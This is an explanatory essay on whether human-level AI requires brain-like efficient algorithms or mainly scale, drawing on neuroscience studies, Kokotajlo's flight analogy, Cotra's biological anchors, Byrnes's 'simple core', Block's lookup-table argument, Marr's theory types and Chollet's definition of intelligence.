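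They showed each network ten images of handwritten digits in counting order, starting from a random digit and returning to zero after nine. The network had 784 units, one for each pixel. At each step, the total input to a unit was

a = x + p

where x is the brightness of its pixel and p is the combined signal from the other units. Training changed only the connections between units, and its sole objective was to make a as close to zero as possible on average. The image determines x, so the network could succeed only by making p roughly equal to −x. In other words, the units had to work out which digit was coming and send signals that would cancel it.

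All ten networks they trained did this, and their predictions sharpened as the sequence went on. The units also specialised, with an average of about 17 carrying predictions and 552 signalling errors. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network could no longer use earlier digits to improve its guesses, and its energy use stopped falling. Disabling the same number of other units made little difference. Tests with small colour photographs gave similar results, though far fewer units specialised.

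Ali and colleagues admit that in their design there is little or no difference between saving energy and predicting the input. They had in effect trained the networks to predict, so it is no surprise that the networks did. It is more interesting that the units specialised without the researchers specifying that they should. The results also depended on how the researchers defined energy. When they penalised only the units' outputs and ignored the energy used by signals between units, the networks used broad, blurry inhibition and made poor predictions.

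In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) later extended the idea to more realistic neurons that send pulses. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) gave a network a series of glimpses of a scene, along with signals for each eye movement, and trained it only to save energy. The network learned to predict what the eye would see after moving by converting positions relative to the eye into positions within the image.

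That conversion is a real calculation that the researchers didn't design. Of these results, it comes closest to supporting the claim that an energy limit can lead to a useful algorithm. However, it concerns vision, and planning or proof may not offer the same steady stream of predictable input. A network that only has to keep its activity low also doesn't need to solve a problem.

### Networks that pass through a small genome

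In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues built a working model of Zador's argument. They used a small network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. Each neuron in the larger network had a binary label. The small network used the labels of two neurons to calculate the strength of the connection between them, and repeating this for every pair produced all the connections in the larger network.

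The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and started again. For handwritten digits, they ran this cycle 500 times. They then tested the rebuilt network before training it further. Guessing would score about 10 per cent on either task.

| Task | Parameters in the full network | Compression | Accuracy when rebuilt | Accuracy after ordinary training |
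|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network compressed about 3,500-fold still played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the first game, so a short set of rules can specify a large, skilled network. Zador's figures imply that the human brain would need compression of about 600,000-fold, over 150 times the highest ratio in these experiments. However, Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome grows very slowly as the brain gets larger.

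The results on learning were less impressive. Rebuilt networks started from a higher level but improved no faster than random ones that had reached the same level. Zador hoped the bottleneck would keep general knowledge and discard the rest, but the evidence for this is mixed. Compressed knowledge of digits slightly slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothes. When the researchers moved only the first two layers of a photograph network to a task with house numbers, the compressed version learned faster than a direct copy. But moving the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

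The benefit was clearest with a simulated running animal. After ordinary training, the animal often moved in odd ways, such as sliding along on its back. Networks rebuilt after roughly fivefold compression made it run normally from the first attempt, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. Limiting the size of the genome seems to have ruled out tricks that worked only in one setting.

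Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't biologically realistic, because it put what an animal learned in its lifetime straight into the next generation's genome. Compressing the description of a large network also doesn't reduce the computation needed to run it, since the rebuilt network has as many connections as before. Similarly, a brute-force program for planning a round trip is shorter than Held–Karp but takes vastly longer to finish. A small genome on its own therefore favours compact instructions, which may be very slow to carry out. Any pressure towards thinking that is fast and uses little energy has to come from the limits on energy and time.

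### A better algorithm or just a larger brain?

In its number of neurons, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates neuron numbers by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the 93 billion she calculated for a primate brain of that size by extrapolating from other primates. One might expect the human brain to be more unusual if human reasoning depended on an especially efficient algorithm.

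The advantage primates have over some other mammals is in their hardware. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh an estimated 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay small enough that 86 billion fit in a brain of about 1.5 kilograms.

Counting cells can't show what they compute. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi approached the question from behaviour instead. In *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity* (2024), they argued that the human brain can process more information, and share more of it between memory, attention and learning, than other animals' brains can, so people don't need special evolved mechanisms for language, number or other abilities. A learner who can hold more items in mind at once can discover rules that a learner with less memory can't, so an increase in capacity can look like a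 new kind of thinking.

This fits the scale-first view better than the efficiency-first one, at least for the step from apes to humans. But it is an interpretation of other people's experiments, and capacity is hard to measure independently of intelligence. The number of neurons is a poor proxy for capacity. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human total. Nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex had under 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a person's. The location of neurons therefore matters a lot, and it depends on the brain's design as well as its size.

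A 2026 paper by Wack argues that brains reorganise as intelligence rises. If so, Cantlon and Piantadosi's account is incomplete. But growth alone requires some reorganisation. If every neuron stayed connected to the same share of the others, a brain with ten times as many neurons would need a hundred times as many connections. Larger brains have to become more divided to keep their wiring manageable. Showing that a new algorithm made the difference would require finding changes in organisation that brain size doesn't explain, and showing that they improve reasoning.

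Zador's account of mammals allows a role for both scale and efficient software. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's lacks. The basic organisation of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, was in place about 100 million years ago, whereas modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. He infers that language and reasoning may have been relatively easy to add to this foundation. On this reading, evolution did produce efficient software, but most of it is old, shared with mice and mainly for seeing, moving and staying alive. Human reasoning may then have come largely from adding more neurons.

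### Patches

Selection can also produce designs that work but are inelegant. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob compared selection to someone who makes things from whatever is lying around. The nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around a large artery near the heart, and comes back up, a detour of several metres. No series of small, useful changes leads from this route to a direct one.

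The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *Kluge* (2008) that the mind has similar faults. A computer can retrieve a file from its exact address, but people find memories through cues and context, so they mix up similar events and forget where they parked. If Marcus is right, copying the brain's algorithms closely would also mean copying many makeshift fixes.

It is often hard to tell whether a feature of thought is a makeshift fix or an efficient use of limited resources. Retrieving memories by cue is unreliable, but it brings up relevant experience without a search through everything a person knows, so Griffiths might well count it as a sensible use of limited computation. Almost any quirk of thought can look clever or clumsy after the fact. A fair test has to specify first what resources each method needs and then work out which method would use the least, as Laughlin did when he measured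 natural scenes to predict how a fly's cells should respond. For reasoning, that would require knowing how many neurons and how much energy and time each available method needs, and neuroscientists don't yet know which methods the brain uses.

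## Does the brain's efficiency show what machines need?

Even if the brain's efficiency comes partly from how it learns and reasons, a machine might not need software that efficient. A machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull, run on food or learn everything in one childhood, so an inefficient program on large hardware could perhaps reason just as well.

### An efficient brain either way

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. He imagines a world in which a fairly simple neural network could do what a person does if developers made it ten times the size of a brain and trained it for ten times as long. Human brains would look the same in that world, he argues. Evolution couldn't have produced the larger, simpler brain, because an animal would have had to feed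 the extra tissue and survive a much longer childhood. Instead, evolution would have accumulated tricks that let a small brain do the same work. Finding those tricks would have required almost no additional search, since natural selection was already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations.

Some of the brain's complexity may add nothing to its abilities. A clever animal with no instincts would have little reason to eat, hide or mate. Kokotajlo therefore suggests that much of what people inherit directs their intelligence towards reproduction. An engineer who wants only the intelligence could leave that part out.

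An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. People would have efficient brains whether or not a large, simple network could do the same job, so this efficiency should barely change anyone's view of such a network. That is a good answer to anyone who infers directly from the brain's efficiency that scaling will fail, but it gives no reason to think the large, simple network would work. Kokotajlo uses aircraft to argue that it would.

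### Engines and early flight

In the late 1800s, a sceptic could have listed many things that birds did and engineers couldn't explain. Birds soared long distances without flapping and steered without crashing, and evolution had needed an enormous number of generations to produce birds. An optimist could have replied that the main obstacle was the engine, and that somebody would build a flying machine within a few years of an engine delivering as much power per kilogram as bird muscle.

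Kokotajlo guessed that the optimist would have been right, then looked for data and found that the Wright brothers' engine had nearly the same power-to-weight ratio as bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines of the period. Their power-to-weight ratio rose over the years, and powered flight arrived at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

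Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that better data would make much difference. Samuel Langley's failure in 1903 is a bigger problem for the view that power was enough. His flying machine's engine weighed about as much as the Wrights' and produced roughly four times the power, yet the machine crashed into the Potomac River twice in the last months of that year. The Wrights succeeded days later with the weaker engine because they had worked out how to control an aircraft. Still, two teams came close in the same year, which fits Kokotajlo's claim about the decade.

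Kokotajlo argues that extra power helps because it makes more designs workable. If engines were 100 times as powerful for their weight, even a crude craft with a rotor at each tip would fly. He claims that extra computing power makes a working AI design easier to find, not that enlarging a failed design would make it work. A bigger engine, similarly, wouldn't have rescued Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine. Kokotajlo's argument is Moravec's trade-off between computing power and ingenuity, supported by a historical case.

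Flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. He would like someone to study other inventions with obvious biological counterparts to see whether flight is typical. The comparison also assumes that size and training time matter for intelligence the way power-to-weight ratio mattered for flight, which he doesn't try to show.

In the analogy, bird muscle corresponds to a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo deliberately left both measures vague. If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed is right, developers passed the mark in total training computation with GPT-4. They haven't reached it in size. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel puts the leading models of 2026 at roughly 5 trillion parameters, compared with about 100 trillion synapses in the brain. So the optimist's "few years" are either nearly over or haven't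 started, depending on the measure.

### Must a machine learn from as little data?

According to Kokotajlo, anyone who cites a property of the brain to argue that AI is hard to build has to show that a machine needs that property and that developers are unlikely to find it soon after they can make machines large enough and train them for long enough. Aeroplanes fly even though they use energy so wastefully that an equally inefficient bird would die. Likewise, people learn from far less data than machines do, but that doesn't by itself show that powerful AI is a long way off.

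Kokotajlo then makes the strongest case he can for the other side. A machine that runs a company, leads an army or designs chips would have to learn from experience on the job. If it learned much more slowly than a person, it would make serious mistakes, and its skills would be out of date by the time it learned them. Researchers have also tried for decades to make machines learn from less data. Larger networks need less, but the trend suggests that even much larger ones would still need more than people do. And since nothing suggests that a learner must be brain-sized to be efficient, years of failure with small networks suggest that big ones may fail too.

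Kokotajlo thinks this is a good argument but isn't persuaded. He hadn't checked its claims, and some seemed false to him. He also suspects that in 1895 somebody could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency, or that learning to control an aircraft would take decades.

In a June 2026 essay, Patel argues that much office work doesn't require human-like sample efficiency, because the tasks are common enough for developers to train models on them directly. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one wouldn't be worth training, but a model can be, because the cost is spread over billions of uses. Other jobs, including software engineering, involve unfamiliar problems every day, and Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

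Human-level reasoning involves unfamiliar problems, so the case that it requires sample efficiency is stronger than the same case for routine office work. But a reasoner needs to be able to handle new problems after training, however it acquired that ability. A model could acquire it through extremely wasteful training, and large language models already pick up some tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Patel replies that this doesn't go far enough. Even after training on trillions of words, a model needs example work from hundreds of experts for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

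Patel also argues that larger models can't close the gap by themselves. He uses a scaling law, which is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The one from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 predicts a language model's error as

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the way that gives the lowest error. With the study's constants (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the size term is then β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It could therefore use less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, and the gap he wants to explain is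 in the thousands at least.

The formula describes one way of training one kind of network, and nobody has tested it anywhere near infinite size. But it suggests that developers will need a better learning method as well as bigger models if machines are to learn from as little data as people do. It can't show how long developers will take to find that method.

### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

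In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) is confident that such a method exists and thinks it could be the basis of a different kind of AI. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His main evidence is the cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections and repeats across about 100 million similar units. A small genome has to specify the whole brain, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet people used this brain to invent farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

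Byrnes guesses that a program of this kind could learn from scratch, and then run at human speed, on something like one gaming graphics card. He expects it to need less than a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. He uses GPT-4 as the comparison, which implies at most 2×10²² FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is at most 2×10¹³ FLOP per second, a rate within Carlsmith's range for the brain but near the bottom.

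Memory looks like a bigger problem. At one byte per synapse, the brain's connections would fill at least 100 terabytes, while a gaming card holds a few tens of gigabytes. The guess can be right only if a program could do without most of that information or store it far more compactly. Byrnes bases it on his view of what the brain computes, and doesn't defend it in the essay. His picture of the cortex is also open to dispute. Zador, for example, puts more weight on inherited structure and less on clever learning.

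Even if Byrnes is right about the cortex, language models might still reach human-level reasoning by a less efficient method. He predicts that they never will, but says he won't argue for this in the essay. His case therefore supports the claim that an efficient algorithm exists, but doesn't show whether machines need it.

An obvious objection is that if such a valuable algorithm existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes concedes that people rarely invent very profitable technologies many years after they become possible. But he cites exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, and notes that mathematicians often work for a long time to find a proof that looks simple afterwards.

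Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the most important reply in the comments on the essay. He expects a weaker and less efficient version of any new method to come first. Its developers would make up for its faults with a very large cluster of chips, perhaps combining it with language models or training it partly to imitate people. He thinks somebody would use such a cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card. He adds that even a simple core may take a long time to find. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but researchers took many years to develop them.

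If Greenblatt is right, large hardware could reach human-level reasoning first even though a compact algorithm exists. But his reply assumes that more computation can compensate for an incomplete method. That has often been true of recent AI but might not hold for a method nobody has seen. Byrnes also doubts that imitation would help, because a person who automatically repeated what others said would probably understand less.

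Another commenter argued that because evolution improves animals in small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm was presumably useful when it appeared. In this view, the algorithm might combine 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover and each making a machine somewhat smarter. Byrnes answered that until the algorithm was almost complete, it wouldn't do anything language models can't already do. A third person compared the task to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Inventors arrived at that engine by building cruder engines that worked, but the copy may not run until the last piece is in place.

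One commenter inferred that most gains come from scale, noting that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, perform about as well but not much better. But these alternatives have a lot in common with the transformer, including how developers train them, so they are a poor guide to what a very different learning algorithm could do.

### The cost of finding a compact program

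A small program that needs little computation to run can still take a great deal of computation to find. The computer scientist Eric Baum made this case in *What Is Thought?* (2004), arguing that the mind is a program that grew from a compact description in the genome. In his view, a short program that accounts for much of experience must have captured real structure in the world, and this is what understanding is. But finding such a program is a hard computational problem, and Baum thought evolution had solved it only with an enormous amount of computation.

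Ajeya Cotra's (2020) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. One of her six approaches adds up the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Sempere (2022) quotes her steps in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*. She assumed that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10,000 each. Over a billion years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

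This table compares that total with some smaller ones. The figure for human ancestors is a rough illustration. It assumes that 100,000 individuals were alive at any time for six million years, each with a brain as fast as Carlsmith's central estimate.

| What the estimate covers | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain for 30 years | 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ |
| Cotra's median estimates for training a network by the methods of 2020 | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
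| Brains of human ancestors since the split from chimpanzees | 2×10³⁴ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Grok 4's training would have to be 200 trillion times larger to match the last row. On the same hardware, that would use about two billion years' worth of the world's current electricity production. If AI researchers had to repeat evolution's search, the efficiency-first strategy would need far more hardware than scale-first developers have ever used.

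Developers almost certainly wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search. With 10⁴¹ operations, a brute-force search could try every program only up to about 17 bytes long, or roughly three words of text, even at one operation per program. Evolution got much further by building on what already worked, and a better search method could get further still. Natural selection gets little information from each animal beyond how many offspring it left, and even the fittest animal can die by accident. Developers training a network, by contrast, calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, then adjust all the parameters at once. Most of the 10⁴¹ FLOP also went into keeping worm-like animals alive. If the step from apes to people is what matters for reasoning, then by the table's figures the search might be several million times smaller, though it would have to start from something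 as good as an ape's brain.

The estimate may be too low in one respect. Sempere objects that anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in. How much computation this adds depends on how realistic the world has to be. Simple games would take little, while detailed physics could take more than simulating the animals' brains.

Cotra treated 10⁴¹ FLOP as something like an upper limit and put more weight on her estimates for neural networks. Those estimates assume that the finished system runs at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her central figure for the brain. They span seven orders of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how long a system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that writes a business plan might not get any for years.

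In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach of estimating AI's requirements from biology. The essay opens with an imaginary argument between him and Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky objects that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody should have expected AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He applies the same reasoning to computation, whether the estimate is based on one lifetime or all of evolution. He argues that the computation AI needs depends on which method people discover, which can't be predicted from biology.

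Cotra's defenders answer that an upper limit is still useful even if the true requirement is far lower. That is fair, but the estimates of the computation in one lifetime and in all of evolution differ by 17 orders of magnitude, and an efficient algorithm could need almost any amount in between, or even less. It is also unclear whether to adjust the brain's figure up or down. The writer Scott Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors*, his account of the dispute, that human designers might do better than evolution's blind trial and error, but that many biological processes are still beyond human technology.

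In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits the report with predicting the AI boom but says its forecast of human-level AI around the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky had also thought the forecast was too late. This doesn't settle the disagreement about method, because the date depended on several other assumptions, including how fast chips and software would improve.

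### Inherited structure as training data

Some people count evolution's search as part of a person's training. On this view, a newborn has already benefited from an immense amount of experience, so comparing a child with an untrained network is unfair. The blogger Dynomight takes this view in *The real data wall is billions of years of evolution*, and doubts that seeing the world, or having a better learning algorithm that developers could simply copy, explains how people manage with so little text.

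Patel disagrees. Like Zador, he argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He thinks evolution more likely supplied the settings and goals for learning, and that people still do the equivalent of training within their own lifetimes. He adds that even if evolution explained why a model first needs trillions of words, it wouldn't explain why the trained model then needs so many examples to learn each extra skill.

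The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much searching it took to find that information. A safe's combination is only a few digits long, yet a thief might have to try a million others first. Dynomight could therefore be right that the brain's learning method took a huge amount of searching to find, and Byrnes could also be right that the method is compact and needs little computation to run.

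Neuroscientists can study working brains instead of trying every possible algorithm. Byrnes expects that once they understand the main idea behind how brains work, some 100,000 existing papers will help to fill in the details, though he says decades of work haven't yet produced that idea. People can also find efficient algorithms by thinking, as Held, Karp and Bellman did for the travelling salesman problem in 1962, but they knew exactly what problem they were solving and could prove that their method worked. AI researchers mostly have to test a new learning method by training networks with it, which is one reason experiments use so much of their computing power.

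## Why might an expensive solution teach little about reasoning?

Researchers who test learning methods mainly by training networks with them could end up with a system that reasons well and still not know why it does. Some people who favour efficient software worry more about this than about the electricity bill. Their argument has four steps:

1. A developer can buy performance with memory, search or data.
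2. A high score therefore doesn't show how much of a problem's structure a system uses.
3. To understand a problem is to know the structure that makes it cheap to solve.
4. So an expensive solution may leave the problem as obscure as before.

"Structure" here means any regularity that lets a method skip work, such as the one that lets Held–Karp discard most routes in the round-trip problem. Brute force finds the same route without using that regularity, so someone could run a brute-force search for 22 minutes, get the best route through 15 cities and learn nothing that would help them find the best route through 20.

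### A machine that looks up every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes the most extreme case, which is based on the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined a huge team of programmers who write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds the conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

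Block's imagined machine, which looks up its replies in a store of prewritten conversations, could converse sensibly for an hour, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers already thought of that pun. In the terms of *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), enough memory reduces the computing to a minimum.

The memory would have to be enormous. Suppose the judge types 300 words and has 1,000 sensible choices for each. The table then needs 1,000³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰⁰, entries. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would run out by the judge's 27th word. Block himself counts 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences an hour. He also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If half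 the sentences are the judge's, even that version has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

The machine's size doesn't affect Block's argument. He only wants to show that sensible behaviour and intelligence are different concepts, so the machine just has to be logically possible. Some philosophers reject even this conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, for instance, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent.

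Block gives a more practical example of a misleading score. A man plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. This guarantees him one point out of two without any chess strategy.

### What a machine that fits in the universe must do

In the real world, adding memory cannot improve performance without limit. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but works out how soon a judge would expose one that had to fit in the universe. He supposes that space could hold one bit in every region 10⁻³⁵ metres across, about the smallest scale that physics seems to allow. With generous rounding, the universe could then store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about five bits per word, so on average each word is as hard to predict as a choice among 32 equally likely ones. This assumption is much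 more cautious than 1,000 choices, but the number of possible messages still passes 10²⁰⁰ after about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the judge would need only about 800 words.

The judge can't ask every possible question, so Shieber also has to explain how a few conversations can show what a machine would do in all the others. He borrows the interactive proof from computer science, in which a checker gains confidence by asking random questions that the other party can't foresee. By his formula, a machine that can handle only half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 500 chance of doing well in more than three quarters of a random sample of 100, and about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance with a sample of 1,000. A machine that keeps passing almost certainly isn't looking up its replies.

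The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with 5 trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 8×10¹³ bits. Even at one bit per reply, it could store replies to every possible message only up to a length of about nine words. A model that copes with arbitrary messages of 100 words must therefore exploit some structure in language or in the world. Real systems differ in how much they use such structure and how much they memorise, but none of them is a pure lookup table like Block's.

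In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the table is finite, because a conversation contains a limited number of bits. Anyone who claims that no computer could pass the Turing test must therefore argue that every program able to pass would be hopelessly inefficient, and nobody is close to proving that. Some philosophers go further and say that the only way to explain how a compact, efficient program could pass is to suppose that it contains abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this claim extremely interesting but takes no position on whether efficiency could make a program conscious. He also credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program might exist but take an exponential amount of computation to find, which would be a problem for the efficiency-first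 strategy.

A high score on long, unpredictable tests shows that a system uses a lot of structure, though not which structure. The premise that a high score doesn't reveal a system's structure is therefore too strong as it stands. Shieber's result depends on the judge's questions being unpredictable. If a developer knows what the judge will ask, the transcript looks just as impressive but gives no evidence of how the system would answer other questions. A benchmark has the same weakness when its answers have leaked into a model's training data.

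### Structure of the wrong kind

Block also describes a machine that simulates a person without memorising anything. It starts with the position, speed and charge of every particle in the person's body, then calculates how they all move, including the fingers that type the replies. Unlike the table, it doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a machine that could do this for an hour might be able to do it for a decade.

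Block doubts that this machine would be intelligent. Many philosophers would disagree, but the argument about expensive solutions doesn't depend on who is right. The builders would have used the laws of physics and a very detailed scan, and could have done so without any idea of how the person reasons. The machine is an even more detailed version of the neuron-by-neuron simulation in Moravec's trade-off, which also replaces invention with computation. It supports the argument better than the table does, because a less detailed version of it might one day be possible.

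Efficient programs can also teach very little. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block cites a version only 200 lines long. The program could fool people briefly, but rarely for long if they set out to test it. A small program is interesting only if it performs as well as the larger one it would replace.

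The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed a more general test, in which an intelligent system must keep the amount of searching from growing exponentially as a task gets longer. Block replies that this is ambiguous. If it means avoiding exponential growth, people may not qualify, since human thinking might only postpone that growth for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some version of his table might qualify for a short conversation. Shieber answers that a ban on exponential storage isn't arbitrary, because it just rules out memorising the replies.

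Such a ban can't be a general test for structure. Held–Karp's storage grows exponentially with the number of cities, yet it uses a regularity that brute force ignores. Structure should instead be judged by comparing two methods on the same problem.

### Marr's two kinds of theory

The vision researcher David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished the theory of a computation, which specifies what is computed and why, from the algorithm, which specifies how. Someone can write a working program without having the theory. Marr's example of the distinction was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Mathematicians can define it exactly without mentioning any procedure, and engineers can calculate it with a fast program or a set of lenses, depending on the equipment available. Marr thought the theory for a given problem had to be found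 only once.

He called this a Type 1 theory. Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. He suggested protein folding as an example. Only a few of the forces on the molecule matter at any moment, but which ones matter keeps changing, so a theory that leaves some out will probably fail. Marr noted that the most promising work on the problem in 1977 used brute force, modelling the molecule and its surroundings in detail and running the simulation until the shape settled.

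A researcher who has failed to find a Type 1 theory can't tell whether one exists. Marr worried that a large program could work while hiding the few decisions that were key to such a theory among many trivial ones. The best version of the claim that expensive solutions teach little is that such a program may well contain the important structure, but nobody can pick it out.

Marr also thought that a Type 2 solution is interesting only if it works, and complained that most large AI programs of his day performed poorly or didn't exist yet. By that standard, today's language models are much more respectable than those programs.

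Reasoning may also have no Type 1 theory. Marr suspected that English grammar might not have one, and that evolution had added one visual ability after another without a single principle behind them. If reasoning is like that, someone who waits for a compact explanation before scaling up may never get one.

An elegant theory can also be incomplete. The vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in simple statistics, such as how often pairs of points match in brightness. Marr admired the theory, but Julesz himself found textures with different pair statistics that people couldn't tell apart. Marr's explanation used a messier set of processes that group parts of the image.

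### Chollet's definition

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) builds the point about buying performance into a definition of intelligence. A developer who can add unlimited knowledge or unlimited practice can reach any level of skill at a given task without making the system better at anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, a system that learns a task well enough scores

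difficulty of generalisation / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the range, with more weight on the ones that matter most to whoever is doing the measuring.

All three quantities are measured relative to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Built-in knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system had before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system received during training, on the same scale. The difficulty of generalisation is the share of the program's information that is missing from the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If this second program also handles new cases, the difficulty is zero, because the task requires no adaptation.

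Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game and end up equally good at it. The difficulty is 0.6 for both. System A starts with 0.1 of the necessary information and gets 0.2 from practice, so it scores 0.6/0.3, or 2. System B starts with 0.4, built in by its developers, and gets 0.5 from much longer practice, so it scores 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. By this measure A is three times as intelligent, although watching them play would not reveal the difference. In Chollet's fuller version, building in more of the answer also lowers the difficulty, which would widen the gap. These figures are invented, and nobody could calculate real ones exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task.

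Chollet also gives an example in which the shortest program is the wrong one. A system has to label points on a line, and has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Baum argued that a short program that accounts for a lot of experience must have captured real structure. His argument is more plausible for a lot of varied experience than for two points, but Chollet is right that a system may need to keep details that look useless at the time.

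Human thinking is efficient only on some problems. Chollet cites research in which people found nearly the shortest tour through a small number of points on a flat map, in time roughly proportional to the number of points. When researchers asked for the longest tour instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet thinks people can do the first task because they use visual strategies that evolved for navigation. An algorithm copied from how people plan tours might therefore reveal more about navigation than about reasoning.

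Chollet's formula leaves out computation. A system that tested billions of candidate rules against three examples could score very well, because it would use little knowledge and little experience. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reads the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power. That is fair for computing power but not for data, because the formula divides by experience. The definition rewards sample efficiency, so it offers less support than it first seems to for seeking an algorithm that runs on modest hardware.

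*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a measure of efficiency that divides the skill a system gains by the sum of the data, energy, time and development required, then multiplies the result by a measure of how well the system keeps itself alive. This covers more of what people mean by efficiency, but data, energy and time have different units, so adding them requires choosing how much weight to give each. Different weights could rank the same systems differently.

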